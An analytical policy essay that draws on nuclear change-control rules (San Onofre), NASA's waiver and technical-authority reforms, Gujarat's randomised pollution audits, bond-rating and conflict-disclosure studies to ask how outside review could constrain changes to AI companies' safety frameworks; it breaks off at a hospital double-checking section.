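An operator that has promised to audit a supplier every year can switch to auditing it every six months on its own, but it needs the NRC's approval to switch to every two years. Every change needs the operator's approval, and only changes that weaken the promise also need the regulator's, so a stricter rule can take effect at once. The test specifies which direction of change matters, unlike SB 53's "material modification", which is undefined.

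A test of commitments and a test of effectiveness can give different answers about the same change. Suppose an emergency plan promises that four people will drive around measuring radiation, and the operator wants to replace two of them with automatic monitors. The operator would be reducing what it promised, but the plan may work as well as before or better. A test of effectiveness allows for that improvement but requires more judgement by the operator. A test of commitments is easier to check, since an outsider can largely apply it by comparing the old and new plans, but it sends some sensible changes to the regulator.

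Under either test, the operator still makes the first decision about whether a change needs NRC approval. A manager who believes that two monitors are as good as two people will not ask for approval, and the NRC may learn of the mistake only after the change has been made.

### San Onofre's new steam generators

San Onofre shows how much depends on that first decision. Southern California Edison ran two reactors there, each with two steam generators, which are tall heat exchangers. In each generator, hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils clean water outside them. The tubes also help keep radioactive material in, so a leak matters for safety as well as power production.

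The old generators were wearing out, and in 2004 Edison ordered replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries as part of a project expected to cost about $680 million. Each new generator was the same height as the old one but had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, a different tube alloy and redesigned vibration-limiting bars. In 2006 Edison told the NRC that it planned to install them under 50.59, without an amendment for the replacement.

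After screening, Edison sent three changes in calculation methods to the full evaluation. In that evaluation, it marked the first seven criteria "N/A", answered "no" to the eighth, and concluded that it could go ahead. It installed the generators in one reactor between September 2009 and April 2010, and in the other between October 2010 and February 2011.

On January 31, 2012, operators detected a leak in the second of these reactors and shut it down. Inspectors found one leaking tube and unexpected wear on many others, some of which had been rubbing against each other. Eight tubes later failed pressure tests. The other reactor, already shut for refuelling, also had unexpected wear. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reported that the NRC blamed vibration caused by the design modifications. Edison announced in June 2013 that neither reactor would run again.

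### What the investigators found

The NRC Office of the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, then examined how the NRC had overseen Edison's use of the rule. Its investigators found at least 14 changes in methods of analysis that appeared in the plant's updated safety report but not in the screening. Two NRC specialists who reviewed the screening for the investigators also found unsupported general claims, such as that the new materials were a "vast improvement".

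NRC inspectors had looked at the same documents in 2009 and found nothing wrong. The inspector who reviewed them had joined the NRC straight from college, and this was about his second inspection of this kind. He spent two or three days on the package, which was one of 35 items his team of three examined. At the average rate, two reactors would have produced about 2,850 screenings and 30 evaluations in the three years between inspections. The team reviewed 8 evaluations, a reasonable share, but only 15 of the changes that Edison had screened out.

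NRC staff gave the operators' periodic reports little more attention. Investigators checked how two NRC branches had handled the 21 most recent updates to plants' safety reports. Staff had reviewed five within the 90 days allowed and nine after more than a year. They were supposed to read the separate reports on changes made under 50.59 at the same time, but only two of the reviews mentioned those reports, and one manager thought another group was reading them.

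The investigators found "no assurance" that the NRC had been right to accept that Edison didn't need an amendment, because nobody could establish whether Edison had considered all the missing changes. They did not conclude that Edison had needed one, and the acting head of the NRC's reactor office said he couldn't decide either way. Some of the 14 might have passed screening properly, but the NRC no longer had the information to tell.

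Edison had a reasonable case. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and only six had done so after an amendment. Edison argued that replacing one widely used stress-analysis program with another revised part of an existing method rather than introducing a new one. Its sample calculations with the two programs agreed to within 1 per cent. NRC officials disagreed about this, though the agency eventually cited Edison for a minor record-keeping violation. One NRC branch chief also said all the signs were that Edison had not known of the error in the computer model used to design the generators.

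That model predicted how water and steam would flow around the tubes, and a 50.59 review could easily miss a serious mistake in it. In 2012 an NRC inspector found that the final safety analysis report (FSAR) had never described how the designers of the original generators modelled the flow. He reasoned that "if the methodology is not in the FSAR, they didn't depart from it". A former regional official added that Edison had made many changes to the old generators over 25 years without recording them in the report. Edison and the NRC were therefore comparing the new design with an incomplete description of the old one.

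### Would an amendment review have caught the fault?

NRC officials gave the investigators conflicting answers. The former head of the regional office called the generators "basically unlicensable". He thought reviewers would have questioned the void fraction, the share of steam by volume in the mixture around the tubes. Edison's design allowed 95 per cent, and he said no other plant exceeded 90. Another senior official said a review would at least have touched on the issues behind the flaw.

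The region's deputy head in 2014 doubted a review would have helped. The fault lay in a model, and he said NRC reviewers might simply accept the output of a model that an operator had described to them. The acting head of the reactor office also thought reviewers would have missed the fault. He pointed out that the leak was small and well within what the plant's safety analysis allowed for, and that the amendment process exists to protect the public, not to save companies from bad investments.

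The argument about the void fraction is more convincing than the other in one respect, because a reviewer can notice an unusual number without finding the error that produced it. But the official who made the argument already knew where the trouble was. A reviewer in 2008 might have asked about the 95 per cent figure, received a confident answer based on the faulty model, and moved on. An amendment would have given the NRC a chance to stop the installation, but the NRC might not have used it.

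The NRC told its staff to learn from the case. A year later, NRC (2015) described 17 follow-up actions, including better assurance that plants comply with 50.59, but the agency kept the rule.

### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed loosening the eight criteria in 50.59, but all eight were still in force on July 9. The Power Magazine article *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency's chairman expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

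NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would make two main changes to the rule. Operators could use numerical estimates of risk, such as how often the reactor core might suffer damage, to show that a change meets neither of the first two criteria. They would also have to preserve safety margins and layers of defence. Using numerical estimates could make decisions more consistent, since "more than minimal" leaves a lot to judgement. The young inspector at San Onofre had wanted the NRC to replace those words with a specific value.

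The second change would let an operator adopt a new method of analysis without an amendment if the NRC had approved the operator's programme for checking that such methods are credible. The NRC argues that modern computer models are often more accurate than those in old safety reports, and that requiring permission discourages operators from using better tools. This is a good argument, but under the change the NRC would approve the operator's process for choosing methods instead of each method. At San Onofre, a rigorous programme might have exposed the faulty flow model. But operators would decide which models their programmes cover, so Edison could have left that one out.

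The same package would give operators more flexibility to change emergency plans. In June the NRC also proposed new security regulations, according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026).

### A baseline for AI companies

An AI company that wanted to copy these rules would first need a baseline, a fixed version of its safety framework that somebody outside the company had accepted. The quality assurance test works because both sides can refer to the programme "as accepted by the NRC". If a company can rewrite the baseline alone, it can remove a commitment in one revision and truthfully report that the next one reduces no commitments.

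With such a text, the simpler test would be fairly easy to apply. The invented company could approve extending its thirty-day hacking test to forty days alone, but it would also need the outsider's approval to limit the test to "company-owned systems", because it would then be promising to test less.

The baseline would also have to describe how the company tests its models and what counts as passing. At San Onofre, the eighth criterion didn't apply to the new flow model because the safety report didn't mention the old model. If a framework requires only "rigorous testing", the company can replace human hackers with a cheap automated scan without reducing any written commitment. If the framework specifies the method, the company would have to show that the scan is at least as demanding, perhaps by testing the same systems both ways.

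The criteria about accidents would be much harder for AI companies to adopt. Nuclear operators can use decades of records to estimate how often a pump fails, and they still argue with inspectors about what "minimal" means. AI companies have no comparable record of how often a model helps someone build a weapon, so they could not detect a 5 per cent increase in that risk. They could start with changes to things they can measure, such as the days of testing, the range of systems tested or the number of attacks a safeguard must withstand.

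AI companies would also need to keep the original baseline for comparison after updating it. Under 50.59, operators compare each change with a safety report that includes their earlier changes, so small increases in risk can add up. If ten changes each made a failure 5 per cent more likely, and each counted as minimal, the failure would end up 63 per cent more likely. An AI company could limit this build-up by comparing every proposal with both the current framework and the version the outsider first accepted, and seeking approval if the proposal fell short of either.

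## NASA: taking waivers away from the programme

A US nuclear operator decides for itself whether a change needs approval, but it must use the regulator's criteria. NASA's space shuttle programme had more freedom. Until 2003, it controlled its own technical requirements and decided when a shuttle could fly without meeting them, while also being responsible for the launch schedule and the budget.

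On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam did, and recommended taking the power to grant waivers away from the programme.

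### How the waivers piled up

NASA kept a list of the shuttle's critical items, the parts whose failure could be dangerous. If NASA couldn't redesign or replace one, the programme could grant a waiver, supported by a written "retention rationale" that explained why the shuttle could keep flying with the part.

By 2003 the list tracked 5,396 hazards. The board counted 4,222 in the most serious category, where a failure would mean losing the shuttle and its crew, and 3,233 of those (77 per cent) had waivers. NASA had left more than 36 per cent of these waivers (over 1,160) unreviewed for ten years. A waiver is meant to be an exception, but one that covers every flight for a decade has much the same effect as weakening the rule, without anyone having to propose the change.

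The total probably overstated the number of separate dangers. According to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, a review after the accident found hundreds of waivers for parts that no longer flew, as well as waivers that duplicated each other or covered equipment NASA had since redesigned. By mid-2005 about 500 remained, not all of them for the most critical systems. But after a near-disastrous engine malfunction in 1999, an independent team had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the accepted risks "invisible" to the programme's managers. The board found that only the most expert users could work the waiver section of the database.

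A committee that reviewed NASA's risk management after the *Challenger* accident said in 1988 that waiver decisions were subjective and followed few consistent criteria. It thought the rationales for waivers were biased towards proving a design safe and sometimes ignored significant evidence against it.

NASA moved away from its requirement on foam more informally. The shuttle's design rules required that the tank not shed debris, but it did so on flight after flight, and over 22 years managers came to treat the foam strikes as a maintenance problem. Two flights before *Columbia*'s last, foam hit one of the booster rockets. The programme cleared the next launch by restating its earlier assessments. While *Columbia* was in orbit, the chair of the mission management team looked up that reasoning and called it "lousy" in an email.

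### Safety staff on the programme's budget

A programme manager with a schedule and a budget to keep will find reasons to grant a waiver. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought somebody else should decide whether to grant one, though it did not think the managers were bad people. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

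NASA's safety staff were in a poor position to object. The programmes they were supposed to check paid for their work, and a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could "buy" from a space centre's safety office. The National Academies committee had noticed the same financial weakness at the Johnson Space Center a decade earlier. One official at Johnson held four roles spanning the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch, he ran a safety review for headquarters that included his own work for the programme.

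Safety staff also lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis. They could either approve the programme's engineering or argue against it in meetings where the other side nearly always had more information. During *Columbia*'s last flight, the safety staff in the key meetings were largely silent.

After *Challenger* broke up in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office independent of the programmes, with direct authority throughout NASA. NASA set up an office at headquarters within months but didn't give its head that authority, and safety work across the agency still depended on other programmes and centres for money. Congress's auditors pointed this out in 1990 and recommended central funding, which NASA did not adopt. Although the safety office was nominally independent, the programmes paid for much of the safety checking for 17 years.

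### What the board wanted instead

In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed that an independent safety body hold one of "three keys" to each shuttle launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two. The board thought this imperfect but agreed that an independent body should be able to stop a launch. Its own proposal went further because, by the time of launch, the programme may have granted hundreds of waivers that nobody has time to reopen.

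The board recommended an independent technical authority that would:

- set and maintain the technical standards for the whole shuttle programme
- be the only body able to grant waivers from them
- analyse hazards and risk trends across the whole shuttle, and own the system for reporting hazards
- decide what counts as an anomaly
- verify independently that a shuttle was ready to launch.

The authority would get its funding directly from headquarters and would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and to direct all of the shuttle programme's safety staff instead of only advising them.

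The board took much of this from the US Navy. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, a manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs approval from both the body with final authority over technical requirements and the body that verifies compliance. The Navy grants few waivers, and its nuclear ships had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, an independent nonprofit that verifies Air Force launches. Those launches failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones.

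These comparisons are suggestive at best. The Navy also trains its crews intensively and keeps the director of its reactor programme in the job for at least eight years. The Air Force and commercial companies launched different rockets with different budgets, so independent checking may account for only part of the gap.

At the invented AI company from earlier, the head of product would no longer have a say over the thirty-day hacking test. A technical authority would control the test's wording and decide whether a model that failed could be released. It would also decide whether the theft through the contractor's laptop counted as a failure, since the head of product might otherwise call the theft an unrelated incident.

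### From one authority to three

In January 2005 NASA launched the Independent Technical Authority under its chief engineer, Rex Geveden, who became responsible for technical requirements and waivers across the agency. He delegated decisions to senior engineers called technical warrant holders. If the shuttle programme wanted to fly with a valve that fell short of a requirement, its manager now had to persuade a warrant holder who did not work for the programme. The handover was untidy, and that June, a month before shuttles started flying again, Hale (2005) acknowledged "some confusion about the status and processing of waivers" in *NASA Internal Memo From Wayne Hale*.

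This version lasted little more than a year. Around 2006, under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA replaced it with three technical authorities, one each for engineering, safety, and health and medicine. Each runs from a senior official at headquarters, through the space centres, to staff assigned to particular programmes.

The reasons for the change were mostly practical. Warrant holders had authority but few staff, so they relied on engineers in the centres' engineering departments for analysis. Those engineers, meanwhile, had lost the final say on the questions they understood best. Moving the authority into the centres put the decisions and the expertise in the same place.

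It also restored some of the dependence the board had wanted to end. A centre director oversees engineers who may have to refuse a programme's request, but the director also wants that programme to keep sending work to the centre. NASA requires people who hold technical authority to be paid from outside the programme, but the colleagues who do their calculations may still charge their time to it.

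| | Before 2003 | The board's recommendation | Since about 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the technical requirements? | The shuttle programme | An independent technical authority | The authorities for engineering, safety and health |
| Who can waive them? | The shuttle programme | The independent authority alone | The authority responsible for the requirement |
| Who pays the reviewers? | Largely the programme | Headquarters | Budgets outside the programme |
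| Whom do the reviewers answer to? | Partly the programme | Headquarters | Centre directors and headquarters |

The programme manager still formally accepts any remaining risk, but the relevant technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable. If the risk is to people's lives, those people or their representatives must also consent. Under the written rules, flying astronauts despite a known fault therefore requires more approvals than changing either Anthropic's or OpenAI's safety framework.

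NASA also created a formal route for dissent. Suppose an engineer thinks a thruster will overheat and the programme manager disagrees. The engineer can accept the decision, disagree but support it, or dissent formally. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and take the document to the next level of management. Either side can keep appealing, up to the NASA administrator. The engineer doesn't need the manager's permission to appeal, but the process depends on senior managers reading the document.

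NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing a crew before retiring it in 2011. That record is only weak evidence that the new authorities made flights safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and if the risk had not changed, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been (111/113)^22, or about 68 per cent. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit, so even a much longer run of safe flights would not have shown which change was responsible.

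### Starliner

The authorities faced a harder test in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts to the International Space Station for the first time. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and the capsule could not move forward until four of them were working again. NASA then spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, could safely return in it.

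Thrusters had also failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and testing before 2019 had shown that they might get hotter than their qualified limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight anyway, "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues", according to a NASA investigation released in February 2026 and quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them*. The technical authorities had to agree to such risks, so they apparently did not block this one. Either they found the argument for accepting it convincing or nobody showed them how serious the problem was.

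The pressure to launch had lasted for years, because the launch date kept slipping a little at a time. Over a five-year period before the flight, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. The Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract with Boeing, also wanted two companies able to carry astronauts. NASA has admitted that it let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission.

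The dissenters had more success, though not easily, once Starliner was in orbit. *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces the investigators' account of the argument. The technical authorities and other groups outside the programme felt that managers undervalued or ignored their input. It took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. One interviewee described people asking why they should bother, since the man in charge was pushing in one direction. Others told the investigators about yelling in meetings.

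Some of the 66 people interviewed also felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. Engineers had been in the same position during *Columbia*'s last flight. They asked for pictures of the damaged wing to find out whether there was a danger, and managers refused because nobody had proved there was one.

This time, NASA did the extra tests and brought the capsule back empty in September. A thruster on the crew module failed on the way down. If the one remaining backup had also failed, anyone aboard would have died. The capsule landed safely, so a crew would probably have survived, but the people who opposed putting a crew aboard had a good case.

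Michigan Public (2026) reported that the investigators called leadership "overly risk-tolerant" but the mission "ultimately successful in preserving crew safety". Both descriptions fit, because the authorities held firm on the most important decision, but only after someone more senior stepped in. Jared Isaacman, who now runs NASA, said the leadership failures extended to the administrator at the time, whom he would have expected to get directly involved. This is a problem for NASA's dissent process because the final appeal is to the administrator.

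The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives a more favourable view of the agency. The panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, considered open retaliation for raising a safety concern "exceedingly unlikely" and had heard no evidence of it. A NASA engineer therefore probably has less to fear from speaking up than an OpenAI employee who watched three safety researchers lose their jobs in October 2026. But the panel also warned that subtler norms could gradually weaken safety, as they had before both shuttle accidents. Engineers who don't fear for their jobs may still stay silent if they expect their concerns to be dismissed.

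NASA's history shows that a safety body can look independent and still fail, as happened between 1986 and 2003. But it is poor evidence of how often technical authorities succeed, because accidents and near misses lead to inquiries with dozens of interviews, while outsiders can find little trace of a waiver that an authority quietly refused.

### Who declares a mishap, and who gets to see the data

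NASA did not classify the Starliner flight as a mishap until February 2026, about 20 months after the thrusters failed. It then put the flight in the most serious category, which includes the two shuttle accidents but also covers a spacecraft's loss of control. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the safety panel, said that declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. In its 2025 report, the panel recommended that NASA make such declarations promptly. The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, and the delay suggests the board was right to care who made that decision.

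The panel also blamed the contract. NASA had bought Starliner flights as a service at a fixed price, and SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that the panel thought this made it harder for the agency to assert its responsibility for the crew's safety. A technical authority can refuse a waiver only if it knows that the hardware falls short, and it may never find out if the manufacturer holds the test data and the contract doesn't require the manufacturer to share them.

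Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the panel thinks technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, enough resources, and lasting support from leaders. The panel worried that departing staff, uncertain budgets and leadership changes threatened NASA's ability to provide them.

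By October 2026 the panel was praising many of Isaacman's changes, according to *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026). It was especially pleased that he had turned the next Artemis mission, originally a Moon landing, into a practice flight in Earth orbit. But it was about to recommend that he re-examine the mission after that, which is now due to land astronauts near the Moon's south pole in 2028. NASA requires the lander to make one uncrewed landing first and restart its engine, but not to show that it can take off and return to lunar orbit. The panel can only advise Isaacman, who makes the decision and wants astronauts on the Moon before President Trump leaves office in January 2029.

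## Pollution audits in India: an experiment on who pays the auditor

In a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, about half the factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual, while the others had to accept auditors they neither chose nor paid. Researchers could therefore measure the effect of the change, which nobody can do for NASA's decision to take waivers away from the shuttle programme, because no similar programme stayed under the old rules. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors whom factories neither chose nor paid were far more honest.

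### How the ordinary audits worked

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified audit firm every year. The auditors visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board.

The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The board could revoke a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. But each factory still chose and paid its auditor, and almost nobody checked the readings.

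Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of factory in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800 at the time), but factories paid an average of about 24,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### The reformed audits

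The experiment covered 473 factories around the Gujarat cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The economists chose at random which factories would move to the new system.

| | Ordinary system (240 factories) | Reformed system (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid? | The factory, at a price it negotiated | A central pool, at a fixed average of 45,000 rupees |
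| Who checked the readings? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | Yes, in the second year |

The colleges came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew how likely a repeat visit was. If each visit had a separate 20 per cent chance of being repeated, an auditor who made ten visits had an 89 per cent chance of at least one repeat.

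In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. This let the economists compare auditors' reports under each system with the factories' actual emissions.

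### What the auditors reported

The legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit, when 59 per cent did. They placed 73 per cent of factories between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19 per cent of the colleges' readings fell in that range. An auditor inventing a number has good reason to choose one like 140, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

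Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings in the ordinary system falsely showed a factory within the limit. The reforms cut these false readings by about 80 per cent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some auditors evidently continued to report false readings, since 39 per cent of particulate readings in the reformed system still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

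In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Firms that did so reported more violations at the factories they had not chosen, so the reforms did not work simply by attracting more honest firms. This is good evidence for structural independence, because the same firm behaved differently depending on who had hired it and who might check its work.

Factories also cut their pollution in response to the reform. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the ordinary group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary group, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11.

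The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, apparently because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When the board's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities more than 70 per cent of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time, and more honest audits made little difference to factories that expected only a letter.

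### A package of reforms

The reformed factories got randomly assigned auditors, fixed fees and repeat measurements all at once, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of payment. There were too few factories to test each part separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A fixed fee does little if the factory can still pick a lenient auditor. Random assignment also does little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. Without repeat visits, an auditor could take the higher fee and still make up the numbers or accept a bribe from the factory.

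Two findings suggest that checking the auditors' work mattered as well as changing who paid them. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell through the previous year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, while the ordinary group showed no such jump. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had recently faced a repeat visit became more accurate at factories in the ordinary system.

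Gujarat made random assignment of auditors compulsory in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, reports that software now matches auditors to factories. Factories again pay for their own audits, at a fixed price, but do not choose the auditor. The experiment did not test this version, though random assignment still makes it hard for factories to shop for a lenient auditor.

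India's national rules of 2025 are less clear about who chooses and pays the auditor. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reported that projects would be assigned to auditors at random. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that companies could also hire auditors themselves, and that the rules left fees to later government guidelines. The rules bar auditors from having financial or other ties to the companies they audit. That ban may not be enough, because Gujarat's original safeguards failed while factories hired their own auditors.

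### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Bond rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued bonds instead of investors, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

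Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain this, since Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, either because it expected higher fees or because the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

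In a summary of the study, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The increase saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974. The distortion was modest compared with Gujarat's, perhaps because investors eventually find out which bonds default, whereas hardly anyone was re-measuring the factories' smoke.

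Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after rating agencies switched to being paid by issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those of agencies paid by investors. The paper interprets the higher ratings as better informed. One possible reason is that companies tell more to an agency they have hired, which would also be an argument for letting AI companies hire their own evaluators.

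Payment by investors also creates conflicts of interest. Fazeli's *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher returns. Investors such as insurers may want those upgrades because rules let them hold less capital against highly rated bonds. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* compared Egan-Jones with three agencies paid by issuers and found that neither payment model consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter than Egan-Jones, and Fitch was more lenient.

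The bond studies indicate that charging issuers probably pushed S&P's ratings up, but that replacing one interested payer with another doesn't make a reviewer neutral. This is a narrower conclusion than "whoever pays gets the answer they want". Random assignment in Gujarat prevented factories from rewarding auditors with more work.

### Is it enough to disclose a conflict?

An easier remedy is to keep the payment and disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins. Some participants estimated how much money was in each jar after seeing it for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers could examine the jar closely and then suggest a value.

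The estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the experiment, a note in large, bold type under the advice told the estimator about this conflict. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the results for six jars worth $18.16 on average:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
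|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $4 more when the estimator knew about the conflict. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more, which was not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, their guesses averaged almost exactly the true value only because large errors in both directions cancelled out.

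The researchers suggest that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, or that they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. The second explanation, called moral licensing, has weaker support. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failures to reproduce a different experiment, in which people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity. Those failures don't undermine the coin results, since deliberate exaggeration alone could explain them.

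In the coin task, people tended to underestimate the jars' value even with honest advice, so an inflated suggestion could bring them closer to the truth. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment with 261 people and four real houses, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $236,000. Those who had to disclose the conflict in their own handwriting suggested about $255,000.

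The effect on advisers has held up reasonably well. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a register of replications, lists Sah's 2019 replication of the researchers' later work as successful. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure changed how accurate the recipients were or how much they discounted the advice. The evidence that disclosure makes advice worse is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leaves the recipient worse off.

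Experiments disagree even about whether disclosure makes advice worse. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, disclosure did not make advisers consider deception more acceptable or make deceptive advice more of a problem. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments in which disclosure does well often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain was defending his own line of research, but the point is reasonable. A reader who learns that an AI evaluator gets a third of its income from the company under review still doesn't know whether the report is too generous, or by how much.

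Disclosure seems to help when people can do something about the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* describes three experiments in which disclosure could be beneficial if advisers were able to avoid conflicts. For example, an evaluator who must publish their shareholdings may sell them first. Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, found that disclosure improved people's decisions when an unbiased adviser was also available. But people were poor judges of when they needed one, so Robertson suggests requiring or subsidising second opinions. For an AI company's board, that would mean getting a second review from someone without the conflict, rather than a longer conflict statement from the first reviewer.

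### What an AI safety review could copy

The easiest part of the Gujarat experiment to copy is taking the choice of reviewer away from the company. The pooled funds that Kalkar and colleagues propose for AI evaluators would do this, but ordinary client-paid certification does not. The experiment also showed that the fee has to cover the work. If a proper review of a change to a safety framework takes six weeks and the fee covers one, the reviewer will be tempted to read only the company's summary.

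Repeat checks would work for some of a reviewer's findings. Suppose a fund assigns a reviewer to the invented company's proposal to limit its hacking test to "company-owned systems". The reviewer applies the old and new wording to the company's last twenty tests and reports that no result would change. A second reviewer, who hasn't seen that report, does the same and finds that the theft through the contractor's laptop would count as a pass under the new wording. The fund can check the record of that test to see who was right.

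The fund could not use the same method to settle a disagreement about whether the change makes a catastrophe more likely, because no instrument can measure the true risk and honest reviewers may differ. A bonus for matching the second reviewer would do harm, since the safest way to earn it would be to guess the conventional opinion. The fund could still check whether the reviewer read the relevant records, considered the strongest objection and reported the facts correctly.

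There are also far fewer AI companies than there are factories in Gujarat, so a reviewer might handle only two framework changes a year. If each review had a 20 per cent chance of being repeated, there would be a 64 per cent chance that neither was. A fund could afford to repeat every important review instead. Learning how a company tests its models takes months, so assigning a new reviewer each time would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where auditors have to learn a client's business, which would suit AI companies better.

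Someone also has to act on what the reviewer finds. Gujarat's board could cut off a factory's electricity, and even then only the worst polluters cut their pollution much. A reviewer's honest objection would probably achieve less if an AI company were free to ignore it.

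## Double-checking in hospitals: how much a second approver adds

An AI company could make outside reviews binding by requiring a reviewer's approval before it changes its safety standards. It could also require a second and third reviewer to approve. In theory, each additional reviewer would stop most of the harmful changes that the earlier ones missed. In hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before a patient gets it, researchers have found a smaller and less reliable benefit.

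### The arithmetic of several keys

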